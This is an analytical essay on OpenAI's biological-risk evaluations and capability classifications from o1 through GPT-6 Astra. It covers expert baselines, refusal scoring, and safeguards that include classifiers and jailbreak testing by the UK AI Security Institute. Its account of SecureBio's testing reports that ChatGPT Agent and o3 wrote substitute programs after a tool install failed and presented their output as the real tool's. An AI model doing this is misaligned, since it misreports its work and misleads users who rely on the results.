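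OpenAI reported in December 2024 that its models did better than the typical expert, and in April 2025 that they did better than about four fifths of experts. A model that answered 40 of 60 questions correctly would fit both descriptions, because the median expert score is equivalent to about 34 correct answers and the 80th percentile to 38. Without an explanation for the change in comparison, someone who reads the cards in order could infer four months of rapid progress even if the scores had stayed the same. OpenAI gave the models' scores only in charts.

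The consensus baseline, which OpenAI mentioned first in all three cards, gives the opposite impression. "None of the tested models outperform the consensus" suggests that experts were still ahead, but the consensus is 48 correct answers, ten more than the 80th percentile, and there may be no individual expert who got that many. Pooling experts' answers is especially effective on a four-option test. If four experts out of ten know the answer and the other six spread their guesses evenly over the three wrong options, the right answer wins by four votes to two.

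If each specialist has a different part of this knowledge, one would expect a large gap between individuals and the panel. A model that scored between 63% and 80% had more of this knowledge than most of the specialists did individually, but less than they had together. With only 60 questions, though, the margin of error on such a score is about 12 percentage points either way, so a model that scored a few questions above 63% might not beat the same experts on a new set.

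### Refusals and the 80% bar

OpenAI's models stayed below the consensus for another year. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) reported in August that o3 was still the best model on this test. Newer models then began to refuse some of the questions. GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessors in December 2025 because of these refusals, and OpenAI calculated that it would have reached 83.33% if every refusal counted as correct.

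GPT-5.5 Pro passed the bar in April 2026 with 81.67%, according to the GPT-5.5 card. That is 49 correct answers, one more than the consensus. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the smaller models in its family, then reached 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. By then, OpenAI was using 80% as the test's indicative threshold. It noted that even Terra's score was lower than GPT-5.5's and suggested that the test might be saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them or mark a threshold.

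GPT-6 Astra's score depends heavily on how refusals are counted. OpenAI reported 63.33%, level with the 80th percentile expert, or 90% with refusals and evasive answers counted as correct. Those figures correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and 6 errors. Blind guesses on those 16 questions would have added about four right answers and raised the score to 70%. But Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, or 86%, and needed only ten of the other 16 to equal the consensus. The refused questions may have been harder, but the model probably knew enough to match the panel, and the low score mostly reflects its safety training.

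### Tests without answer options

For o1, OpenAI also wrote 50 open-ended questions on tacit knowledge. Gryphon found virologists and molecular biologists who described problems from their own careers and how they had solved them, focusing on fixes that are not widely known. OpenAI reported that all the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 percentage points (five or six questions) and that o1 was only slightly better than o1-preview.

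OpenAI gave no human score for this set of questions, so the result cannot show whether o1 matched experts. A human baseline would have been useful because each question came from one scientist's experience, and other specialists might have done badly. OpenAI also marked answers against a single ideal response, which could penalise a different fix that would have worked. It treated the set as background evidence and did not list it among the biology tests for o3.

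TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, is a more careful attempt at the same thing. Wallace and colleagues describe how the company built it:

1. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly.
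2. For each protocol they wrote three short-answer questions. Each question introduces a mistake in carrying out a step and describes the failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong. The mistakes concern physical steps of the kind that people learn by doing.
3. Other experts checked the questions, and OpenAI kept 52 protocols out of more than 100, which left 156 questions.
4. Twelve other PhD scientists took a reduced version with one question from each protocol.

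OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile score among those 12 scientists. On such a small panel, that figure depends almost entirely on the third-best person, so a different 12 scientists could easily have produced a different threshold. OpenAI has not reported the median score, how much time the scientists had, or whether they could consult anything. The low figure suggests that the questions are hard even for people with the right training, or so specific to one laboratory's habits that outsiders struggle with them.

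OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version scored highest, one percentage point above o3, and that GPT-5.2 later scored three points above GPT-5.1. The test is too small to distinguish either lead from chance. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a clear lead over the experts. It scored 48.44%, with an upper bound of 63.46% that OpenAI calculated by counting refusals as correct. On the questions it answered, it was right about 57% of the time.

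OpenAI thinks that this test, too, may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it. This is surprising because the best model still gets many questions wrong. It makes sense if OpenAI means that models now score so far above the 36.4% threshold that it no longer distinguishes between them, but then a stricter threshold might work as well as a new test.

### Can a written question capture unwritten knowledge?

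Tacit knowledge includes both facts that people could state but haven't written down and skills they learn through practice. A baker can tell an apprentice in one sentence that a recipe needs less water on a humid day, even if no cookbook mentions it, but the apprentice learns how the dough should feel by handling a lot of it. A multiple-choice question can only test the first kind of knowledge, because one of its four options has to state the answer in words.

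The Gryphon questions may not test unwritten knowledge at all. Language models learn from recorded material and have never worked at a bench. When a model picks the right option far more often than the 25% expected from guessing, its training data probably included the fact or enough information to work it out. If so, the questions test knowledge of rare facts that somebody recorded in a thesis, a forum post or the supplement to an obscure paper.

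The effect of web access fits this view. OpenAI found that browsing raised o3's score by 7 percentage points, or about four questions. Since the questions were never published, o3 must have found the facts it needed, or clues to them, online. The evidence is weak, because four questions is a small difference and o4-mini gained nothing from browsing.

SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT Agent also show that some knowledge that seems known only to a few experts is published, and that a model can find it with a thorough search. SecureBio selected ten questions from its World-Class Biology test, which covers expertise that very few scientists have. Answering them depended mainly on searching the literature thoroughly, and in some cases the information appeared in only one publication. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that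 o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the difference between the two models.

TroubleshootingBench is harder to dismiss in this way because its protocols are not online and its questions are not multiple choice, so a model that does well is probably reasoning from general knowledge of how experiments fail. But an expert has already done part of the troubleshooting by noticing what happened and choosing which details to include in the question. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter and may leave out one that the model needs.

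The best defence of these tests, even if most of this criticism is right, is that a beginner lacks hard-to-find facts as well as unwritten ones, so the distinction matters little for judging risk. A specialist can ask a colleague, but a beginner who doesn't know that the crucial paper exists gains nothing from its publication. OpenAI's definition of High capability also depends on what a novice could not otherwise have done, so access to obscure facts is relevant whatever made them obscure. SecureBio describes its written virology test as covering tacit knowledge needed for practical laboratory work.

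This defence works for expertise that people can put into words, but it does not show how much of the barrier that expertise makes up. OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help people considerably, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. OpenAI also reported that the experts found the model got some details wrong in ways that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts were more worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

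OpenAI's rating of o1 depended on the same distinction. In the o1 system card, OpenAI reported that its models beat the median expert on tacit knowledge, but also reasoned that they could not replace hands-on skill. Both statements can be true only if the Gryphon test misses much of that skill.

Anthropic has reported that the experts it surveyed disagree about how large a barrier tacit knowledge is. If the barrier is mainly facts that insiders pass on by word of mouth, then a model that outscores four fifths of specialists has removed much of it. If it is mostly manual skill and visual judgment, the same score is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model, and only a trial in which novices attempt real laboratory work could measure how much the model helps them.

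## How did long-form answers by models compare with answers by experts?

A person trying to make a biological weapon would need not only short answers to troubleshooting questions but also long answers that set out a whole procedure in enough detail to follow. OpenAI used a set of long-form biorisk questions to test whether its models could write these long answers. For o1, it also asked biologists to compare the model's answers with those of experts who had used the internet, and the biologists usually preferred the model's. Of the comparisons with experts in the o1 card, this one favoured the model most strongly. OpenAI still rated o1 Medium, and it left this comparison out of the cards for o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

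### The questions and the grader

The questions cover sensitive information about the five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat: Ideation, Acquisition, Magnification, Formulation and Release. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, along with detailed rubrics for scoring the answers.

Marking long answers by hand takes time, so OpenAI had the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview do it. OpenAI checked the model's marks against the judgement of one biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's comments. It did not report how often the model and the expert agreed. One expert is a weak check, because another might have marked the same answers differently. o1-preview was also grading its own answers and those of closely related models, so it could easily miss errors it would have made itself.

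By this grading, the pre-mitigation versions of o1, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did well on the last four stages, often much better than GPT-4o. All of them did poorly on Ideation. The o1 card gives no human score on the same scale, so these results show progress between models but not how the models compare with people.

### OpenAI's 2024 studies with people

OpenAI had earlier used long-form questions of this kind to measure uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone attempted five research tasks from Gryphon, one for each stage. Each task concerned a different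 process and biological agent, so that the answers together would not provide instructions for any one weapon.

A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the scores. An accuracy score of 10 meant that the answer included every key step. Participants who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, since those steps would also fail in a laboratory.

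Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness, which measured whether answers included the unwritten details needed to carry out the key steps, was 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 points higher among the students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it noted that the accuracy result would have been significant if accuracy had been the only outcome tested. With 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects, so it does not show that GPT-4 made no difference.

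The experts' larger gain is also hard to interpret, because they had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 still brought the students up to the experts' baseline, though OpenAI cautioned that the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

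OpenAI ran another study for GPT-4o, in which experts and novices answered questions about the same five stages with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse to answer. OpenAI published the pass rates only in a chart and did not say how many people took part. It later compared o1's answers with those of the experts who had used the internet.

### o1 against the experts' best answers

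OpenAI first reported the comparison in its *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covers o1-preview and o1-mini despite its title. OpenAI added o1 in the December 2024 card.

Evaluators compared a model's answer with an expert's and chose the better one on accuracy, understanding and ease of execution. OpenAI picked the expert's answer at random from the three highest-scoring answers by experts with internet access in the GPT-4o study. It formatted that answer to control for differences in style. In September, 44 biologists made 5,575 comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported "thousands of comparisons" by 46 biologists.

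The table shows how often evaluators preferred the model's answers to the experts'. All the figures are for pre-mitigation versions, because the released o1 models consistently refused to answer at some stages.

| Model | Card | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
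| o1-preview | September 2024 | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 75% | 69% | 80% |

o1 won three comparisons out of four on accuracy, and it did so against better answers than a typical expert would have written. In the January 2024 trial, 25 experts worked with the internet alone. If the GPT-4o study was about the same size, the three best answers came from roughly the top eighth of the group. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, was already level with these answers on accuracy.

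The large number of comparisons makes the win rates look more precise than they are. If OpenAI divided the 5,575 comparisons evenly among the five model versions it tested in September, each version had about 1,100, and the margin of error on a win rate would be about 3 percentage points. But that calculation treats every comparison as independent, and many of them involved the same texts. OpenAI did not state the number of questions. The o1 card refers to "the four physical success biothreat information questions", meaning those on the stages after Ideation, which suggests that there may have been only five in all. Five questions with three expert answers each would give only 15 human texts to compare the models against, so a few weak ones could have changed the results considerably.

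OpenAI also combined the results across stages, so readers cannot tell whether the o1 models beat the experts at every stage or whether wins at some stages hid losses at others. A loss on Ideation is possible, since the models had done badly on it in the automated grading.

### What a preferred answer can still get wrong

A model can have a high win rate against experts and still give many wrong answers. Suppose a procedure has ten necessary steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time and an expert 80% of the time. The judge prefers the answer with more correct steps and picks at random when they tie. With these invented numbers, the model wins about 73% of the comparisons, close to o1's result for accuracy. But it gets all ten steps right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so about 65% of its procedures would fail, compared with 89% of the expert's.

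The January 2024 trial dealt with this problem by withholding points for steps that came after a missing one. Judges comparing two answers may also notice a fatal error in one and prefer the other, but if both contain fatal errors, the judges still have to choose a winner.

The figures for ease of execution should be treated with particular caution, because the evaluators read the procedures but did not carry them out. A procedure that leaves out a difficult step can look easier than one that includes it. In September, o1-mini had the highest win rate for ease of execution, although it trailed o1-preview on accuracy and its answers were no easier to understand than the experts'. Perhaps it wrote simpler procedures, which would help a novice if they worked. If they did not, a novice might be less likely than an expert to notice.

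Some of the models' advantage may also come from experts writing down less than they knew. In the January 2024 trial, OpenAI noticed that language models tend to write long answers with a lot of relevant information, while people do not always record every detail they find. Participants in that trial took roughly 20 to 30 minutes per task. If the experts in the GPT-4o study worked at a similar pace, o1 beat good answers written in about half an hour, and the experts might have done much better with a day. Giving both answers the same formatting would not remove the difference in detail. OpenAI also did not say whether the evaluators knew which answer came from the model.

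These doubts are about how far o1 was ahead of experts. They give much less reason to think its answers were poor, because people with relevant PhDs chose them over strong human answers most of the time.

### Six experts and a week with the model

The six biologists who worked with a model for a week also answered long-form questions. OpenAI published their opinions of the model but no scores, so the exercise did not produce an expert baseline.

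OpenAI's September card, which gives the fuller account, reports that the experts using the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview found it consistently accurate on matters they already knew and helpful in adapting protocols to new conditions. Two said that it helped them organise results and gave more detail about technical protocols in lay terms, which is the feedback most relevant to novices. The model also invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols, and some experts preferred the internet for narrow questions.

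In December, OpenAI reported that o1 sped up searching for all six experts and gave two of them information they would not have found online, the same counts as for o1-preview. OpenAI did not say whether the same people took part in both exercises or how the second related to the first.

Such impressions are weak evidence of uplift. In the January 2024 trial, people with GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people without it, but they finished no faster and did not rate the tasks as easier, so how helpful a model feels may be a poor guide to how much it helps. The week-long exercise was more realistic than the head-to-head comparison in one way, though, because the experts could ask follow-up questions and challenge answers that looked wrong, as a real user would.

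### Why o1 was still rated Medium

In both cards, OpenAI's reason was that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not replace the hands-on laboratory skill that non-experts lack. OpenAI added that this help might be a "leading indicator" of future developments.

The head-to-head result is compatible with the Medium rating, which concerned help for experts, because a model that writes better answers than strong experts can presumably help them. High concerned help for novices or with novel threats, but the comparison included no novices and its questions were not about inventing new threats. OpenAI relied on specialists from Signature Science to assess novel threats, and said they did not find that o1 gave significant uplift beyond existing resources.

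The claim about novices has less evidence behind it, because OpenAI reported no trial of o1 with novices. The January 2024 study gives the claim some indirect support. OpenAI concluded from it that dangerous information was already easy to find online. Because bioterrorism has still been rare, OpenAI thought the main obstacle was more likely to be access to laboratories and expertise. If so, improving a model's written answers would help novices little. But students in that study matched experts on two tasks with the help of a much weaker model than o1, which shows that a model can close part of the gap in knowledge, though not necessarily in manual skill.

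*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on LessWrong, questions the evidence for o1-preview's rating. The model matched experts who could search the web on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, and the post argues that this is no evidence that the model cannot meaningfully assist a novice. The argument is stronger for the long-form answers, because a full written procedure is closer to what a novice would ask for. OpenAI may well have been right that o1 could not make up for a lack of laboratory skill, but it did not test how far a novice could get with o1's advice. This mattered because OpenAI's policy did not allow it to release a model that still rated High with its safeguards in place.

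### How the comparison disappeared

By February 2025, OpenAI had stopped reporting how its models' long-form answers compared with those of experts. Its *Deep research* card, for a system that searches the web and writes long reports, includes the long-form questions but neither the head-to-head comparison nor the exercise with six experts. OpenAI rated deep research Medium and warned, more strongly than before, that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats.

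In April, OpenAI reported that the helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% at every stage, and that the test was reaching saturation. In July, it again reported scores above 20%, for ChatGPT Agent and for o3 with browsing. OpenAI did not explain why it chose 20% or say what an expert would have scored. A reader unaware of the o1 comparison might assume from "above 20%" that the models were far worse than experts.

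A 20% minimum is an odd basis for calling a test nearly saturated. One possible explanation is that Ideation had been the o1 models' weak point, so a respectable score at every stage meant no obvious gap remained. OpenAI wrote in both cards that the models it tested seemed able to bring together relevant information across all five stages. On this reading, the test was saturated because it could no longer serve as a warning, even though the models could still have scored higher.

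OpenAI did not explain why it dropped the head-to-head comparison. Cost is a likely reason, since it had written in January 2024 that studies with people need a considerable budget for pay, software and security. Each study also shows dangerous material to more people. Later models also had limited room to improve, because o1 was already winning 69% to 80% of the time against a fixed set of answers. OpenAI could still have repeated the o1 result in the o3 card for context. It continued to consult experts, including the seven who tried ChatGPT Agent, but it asked them to rate the model and did not report comparisons between the model's answers and other experts' answers.

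OpenAI was still using the long-form questions in August 2025, with o1-preview grading the answers of much stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states only one finding, that the helpful-only version seemed able to bring together information across all five stages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares two OpenAI models that anyone can download with three from other developers, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's models could browse the web in this test and the others could not, so even the models were not compared on equal terms.

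In 2026, OpenAI judged whether GPT-6 Astra had High biological capability using four tests with multiple-choice or short answers, rather than the long-form questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* card similarly lists "closed-ended" questions on biorisk knowledge alongside ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench. Multiple-choice and short-answer questions are easier to mark and to give to a panel of experts, but they do not require a model to write out a whole procedure.

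## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability but not o3?

OpenAI rated o1 Medium and, just over seven months later, released ChatGPT Agent with the safeguards it requires for High capability. Between the two, it released o3, which it judged to be below High. o3 and ChatGPT Agent did almost equally well against the expert baselines, so OpenAI must have treated them differently because of other evidence or because of how it chose to act when it was unsure.

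### From hands-on skill to "on the cusp"

OpenAI rated o1 Medium, reasoning that a novice would need hands-on laboratory skill, which a model cannot replace. The 2024 paper *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* quotes this reasoning and counts OpenAI's tests among the few empirical studies of whether language models make laboratory work easier for people who want to cause harm. The paper also cautions that setting a threshold for higher-risk models is hard.

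Two months later, OpenAI no longer gave this reason in its summary of the biology results for deep research, which it also rated Medium. It warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and wrote that it expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future.

The main reassurance about novices came from outside experts who had seen the test results and used the model a little. They thought that deep research would not "fully" enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This was evidence that the model did not meet the 2023 definition of High. It would be weaker evidence under the 2025 definition, which requires only "meaningful" assistance, because a model can help a novice a good deal without fully enabling them.

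In the o3 card, OpenAI repeated almost word for word its warning that its models were on the cusp of High capability. The Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 did not reach High, but OpenAI did not explain in its biology summary what o3 still lacked. It repeated its earlier argument that the added risk from experts was limited, which is irrelevant to a threshold about novices. OpenAI added protections even though the group's decision meant it did not have to produce a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it argues that its protections are good enough for a High model.

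### The warning of June 2025

On 18 June 2025, two months after the release of o3, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it wrote that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse. OpenAI was planning laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless stand-in tasks, but it would not wait for the results before strengthening its safeguards, and it did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack.

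Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). He worried that people without a background in biology might use models to replicate threats that experts already know well, but he did not think models could yet create entirely new ones. He also said that the safeguards needed to be nearly perfect, and that blocking 99% of harmful uses would not be enough.

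OpenAI told the public to expect its first High capability model but gave no date, and it released ChatGPT Agent 29 days later. Both the announcement and the start of work on safeguards came before the company published any of the agent's results.

### The same scores, a different verdict

The table shows how the two models did against each expert baseline OpenAI reported for them. It uses OpenAI's 2025 names for the baselines.

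| Test and expert baseline | o3 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, median (42%) | passed in April, failed after a correction in July | failed |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, consensus (54%) | failed | failed |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge test, 80th percentile (63%) | passed | passed |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge test, consensus (80%) | failed | failed |
| SecureBio virology questions, average (40%) | passed | passed |

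The only difference between o3 and the agent on these baselines favours o3, and it disappeared when OpenAI removed suspected contamination. Earlier models had also already passed every baseline that the agent passed. Deep research passed both the 63% and the 40% baselines in February, when OpenAI rated it Medium. It also beat the expert average on BioLP-Bench, where o1 had fallen just short.

The largest reported gain on these tests came with o3, before ChatGPT Agent. The best deep research score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended was 28%, and OpenAI first reported a best score of 43% for o3. Contamination explains some of that rise, and the 43% came from a helpful-only model, while the 28% came from one with safety training. Even so, someone looking only at the published scores would have expected any change in classification to come with o3 in April.

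### Small gains that add up

In the agent's card, OpenAI described the agent as an incremental improvement on models that were already on the cusp of High. It argued that recent gains might each look minor but that several together could carry a model across the threshold. It acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary.

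A hypothetical example shows why this argument is persuasive. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that its current model has crossed a threshold, and each new release adds 5 percentage points. No release will look very different from the one before it. If the company waits for a model to stand out, it will still be waiting after ten releases, when the chance has reached 60%. It could instead act once the chance reaches 30%, which happens at the fourth release, even though that model would score much like the third. If OpenAI reasoned this way, the similarity between o3 and ChatGPT Agent doesn't count against its decision.

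But the argument does not explain why OpenAI waited until ChatGPT Agent. o3 was also an improvement on a model that was on the cusp, so OpenAI could have added up the gains in April and treated o3 as High. To apply the argument consistently, a company has to decide how probable it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before the company acts, and OpenAI has not published that probability.

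The Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the launch as High without a finding that the model had reached that level. The decision also matches none of the three outcomes the framework sets out for the group's review. It is closer to Anthropic's rule for models that the company cannot show to be safely below a threshold.

### What SecureBio found

The most useful evidence of a difference between the two models came from SecureBio. Eight members of its AI team used a helpful-only version of the agent. They found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that required little searching, but better on tasks that required finding and analysing several sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to someone with harmful aims.

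SecureBio's clearest figure is the agent's score of four out of ten on the World-Class Biology questions, compared with o3's average of 1.5. If the agent were no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. The result therefore suggests a real improvement but does not establish one.

Other results were mixed. The agent scored below o3 on small samples from two unpublished tests about human pathogens and molecular biology. But the product seemed to have changed during the testing. It had started to answer after a few seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, so these scores probably understate its ability. The agent almost always completed a DNA design exercise perfectly and partly succeeded at a computer-based task about obtaining a pathogen.

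ChatGPT Agent failed to install a biological design tool, wrote its own substitute programs, and presented their output as the real tool's. o3 had done the same after similar failures. An experienced scientist might notice the substitution, but a novice who relied on the agent might build on false results.

Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the agent by hand for about ten hours. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. It could also handle a request with several parts, such as background knowledge, experimental design and practical help, in a single exchange. The tests with expert baselines could not measure this improvement because they consist of separate questions with short or multiple-choice answers. A novice with a long project might benefit more from an assistant that can connect the stages than from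 one that answers a few more test questions correctly.

### What the seven experts and the novices found

Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts tried a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent and rated its success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. On questions about protocols, troubleshooting and specialist knowledge, they judged it on average to be equivalent to a subject matter expert. It did worse on tasks that required tools, partly because of incomplete responses and technical faults. The experts thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, but warned that its errors could set a user back by months.

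This evidence supports the view that the agent was highly capable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI treated the agent differently from o3. In the survey, the experts were asked to compare the agent with other models they knew, but OpenAI published neither those comparisons nor a rating for o3. The score of 7.7 is an average over the tasks the experts chose to attempt, and a project in which one wrong detail causes months of delay could fail even if most of the advice is good.

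OpenAI ran one study with novices, though its purpose was to test the safeguards. A contractor recruited people with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on dangerous biological material, with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and had ChatGPT Agent for the other.

On the first topic, people with the agent averaged 50.5% and people without it 44.7%. On the second, the averages were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, which it had defined as 0.6 standard deviations. A moderate effect remains possible, because the 5.8-point difference on the first topic has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

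The participants used an early version of the product with its safeguards in place, so a small effect could mean that the safeguards worked, that the underlying model could provide little help, or both. OpenAI did not report the same study with a helpful-only version. That study would have addressed the definition of High more directly than any expert baseline, and without it OpenAI was unlikely to get definitive evidence that the model did or did not meet that definition.

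### What the High verdict changed

Because it treated the agent as High, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical instructions on biology that could be used for good or harm. One automated system flagged conversations about biology, and a second, slower one judged whether the content was dangerous and could block it. These systems covered all of the agent's traffic, and OpenAI could ban users who sought dangerous help.

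OpenAI tested the agent's safety training without its monitoring systems, using difficult prompts from people with relevant PhDs who were trying to extract forbidden information. The agent responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI had rated below High, as it had o3. OpenAI intended the monitoring systems to catch the remaining unsafe responses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven attacks that worked broadly against early versions, and OpenAI patched all of them before release.

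OpenAI had already applied early versions of the same protections to o3, so treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability made less practical difference than it might seem. But OpenAI had chosen to add the protections to o3, whereas the High classification made them a condition of the agent's release and required the Safety Advisory Group to agree that they were sufficient.

### Sensible caution or a missing test?

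The case for OpenAI's decision is that underestimating the agent could do far more harm than overestimating it. If the agent was really below the High threshold, OpenAI inconvenienced some honest biologists and spent money on unnecessary monitoring. If it was above the threshold, releasing it with weaker protections could have led to a serious attack. Nobody can say exactly where a model begins to give novices meaningful help, so a company that insists on proof will probably act too late. Heidecke's demand for near perfection reflects the same concern about rare but very harmful failures.

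The case against the decision is that OpenAI had a threshold but published no test for crossing it. The LessWrong post on the rewritten framework had already criticised the definition of High for not specifying how many novices a model must help. The agent's results could have supported either verdict. If OpenAI had announced in July that the agent was below High, it could have cited the two missed ProtocolQA baselines, the lack of progress on virology, and the experts' warning about costly errors. OpenAI must therefore have relied on some further rule or judgement, but it did not say what that was.

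OpenAI was right to be cautious about ChatGPT Agent, but that makes its decision on o3 harder to defend. In April it already believed that its models were on the cusp of High capability, and o3's scores were nearly the same as the agent's. SecureBio's finding about search is the best published reason for treating the two models differently, though it comes from small samples. Safeguards may also have mattered. By July OpenAI had spent months preparing them, and a company that can add protections with little extra effort has less reason to demand proof that they are needed. OpenAI has not said that the readiness of its safeguards influenced its view of the agent's capability.

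OpenAI's classification of o3 soon affected its decision about publishing the weights of gpt-oss. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues studied the risks of publication by training a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible on biological risk and comparing it with o3, which they described as below High. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on all the others. Although this was meant to be reassuring, a score near o3's was weak evidence that a model was below the threshold, because ChatGPT Agent had also scored close to o3 on several tests and OpenAI had treated it as High a few weeks earlier.

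### Expert scores become indicative thresholds

OpenAI linked expert scores to a High classification more explicitly in 2026. In the GPT-6 Astra card, published that September, it listed four tests for High biological capability, each with an indicative threshold based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Threshold | Expert score used | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
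| SecureBio virology, select all that apply | 31% | 80th percentile | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 80th percentile | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge test | 80% | consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI confirms in the Astra card that the 80% threshold is the old consensus baseline. It had used this figure as a comparison in the o1 card and later made it a formal warning level. OpenAI has fewer human scores to draw on for the more severe Critical level. It set most of those thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described the task as difficult.

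The Gryphon threshold for High is more demanding than the other three because it represents a whole panel rather than a strong individual expert. If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile there too, the threshold would be 63%. Astra would then have passed narrowly without any adjustment for refusals, as would deep research, o3 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI has not explained why it holds models to a higher standard on this test.

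OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High after noting that it exceeded three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI did not say how many a model must exceed. ChatGPT Agent and o3 both scored below the thresholds on ProtocolQA Open-Ended (54%) and the Gryphon test (80%), so neither could have exceeded more than two. A rule requiring three would have left ChatGPT Agent below High, so OpenAI's precautionary decision in 2025 to treat it as High was stricter than such a rule.

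### How refusals affect the result

GPT-6 Astra exceeded the Gryphon threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. GPT-Rosalind-6, a specialised model released on 30 October 2026, offers a check on this method. It has the same weights as Astra, according to a report on OpenAI's card by the news outlet Infobae. OpenAI changed only which requests the model would answer and who could use it.

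GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the Gryphon questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra. OpenAI scored the model's most common answer over 32 attempts at each question. The model got 47 of 60 questions right (78.3%), one fewer than the experts' consensus. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the model scored 85.0% and exceeded the threshold. Like Astra, it exceeded three of the four thresholds after this adjustment, and OpenAI classified it as High.

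The comparison confirms that Astra's unadjusted score understated its ability, since the same weights scored 15 points higher when the model refused less. It also suggests that Astra's adjusted score of 90% was too high, because a version that answered most of the questions could reach only 85% even with every remaining refusal counted as correct. The model's true accuracy is probably between 78% and 85%, about the same as the expert panel's. OpenAI's choice to count refusals as correct therefore determined whether GPT-Rosalind-6 passed this test, though one more correct answer would have brought it level with the threshold.

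### From "treat as" to "meet"

OpenAI kept the precautionary wording for its next major model, writing in August 2025 that it had decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". It used firmer wording in 2026, but not consistently.

| Model | Date | OpenAI's wording on biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | results "met" the threshold for High; also "treating" the launch as High |
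| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | "treating" all three models as High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | "reaches" High; also "precautionarily treated" as High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | "meet" the threshold for High |

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses both kinds of wording for the same results. The company may have meant that the test scores had met their thresholds and that it was therefore treating the model as High. The distinction would be useful, since a model can exceed an indicative threshold without being able to help a real novice. But OpenAI did not draw it explicitly, and the introduction to its GPT-5.6 card a month later again used only "treating".

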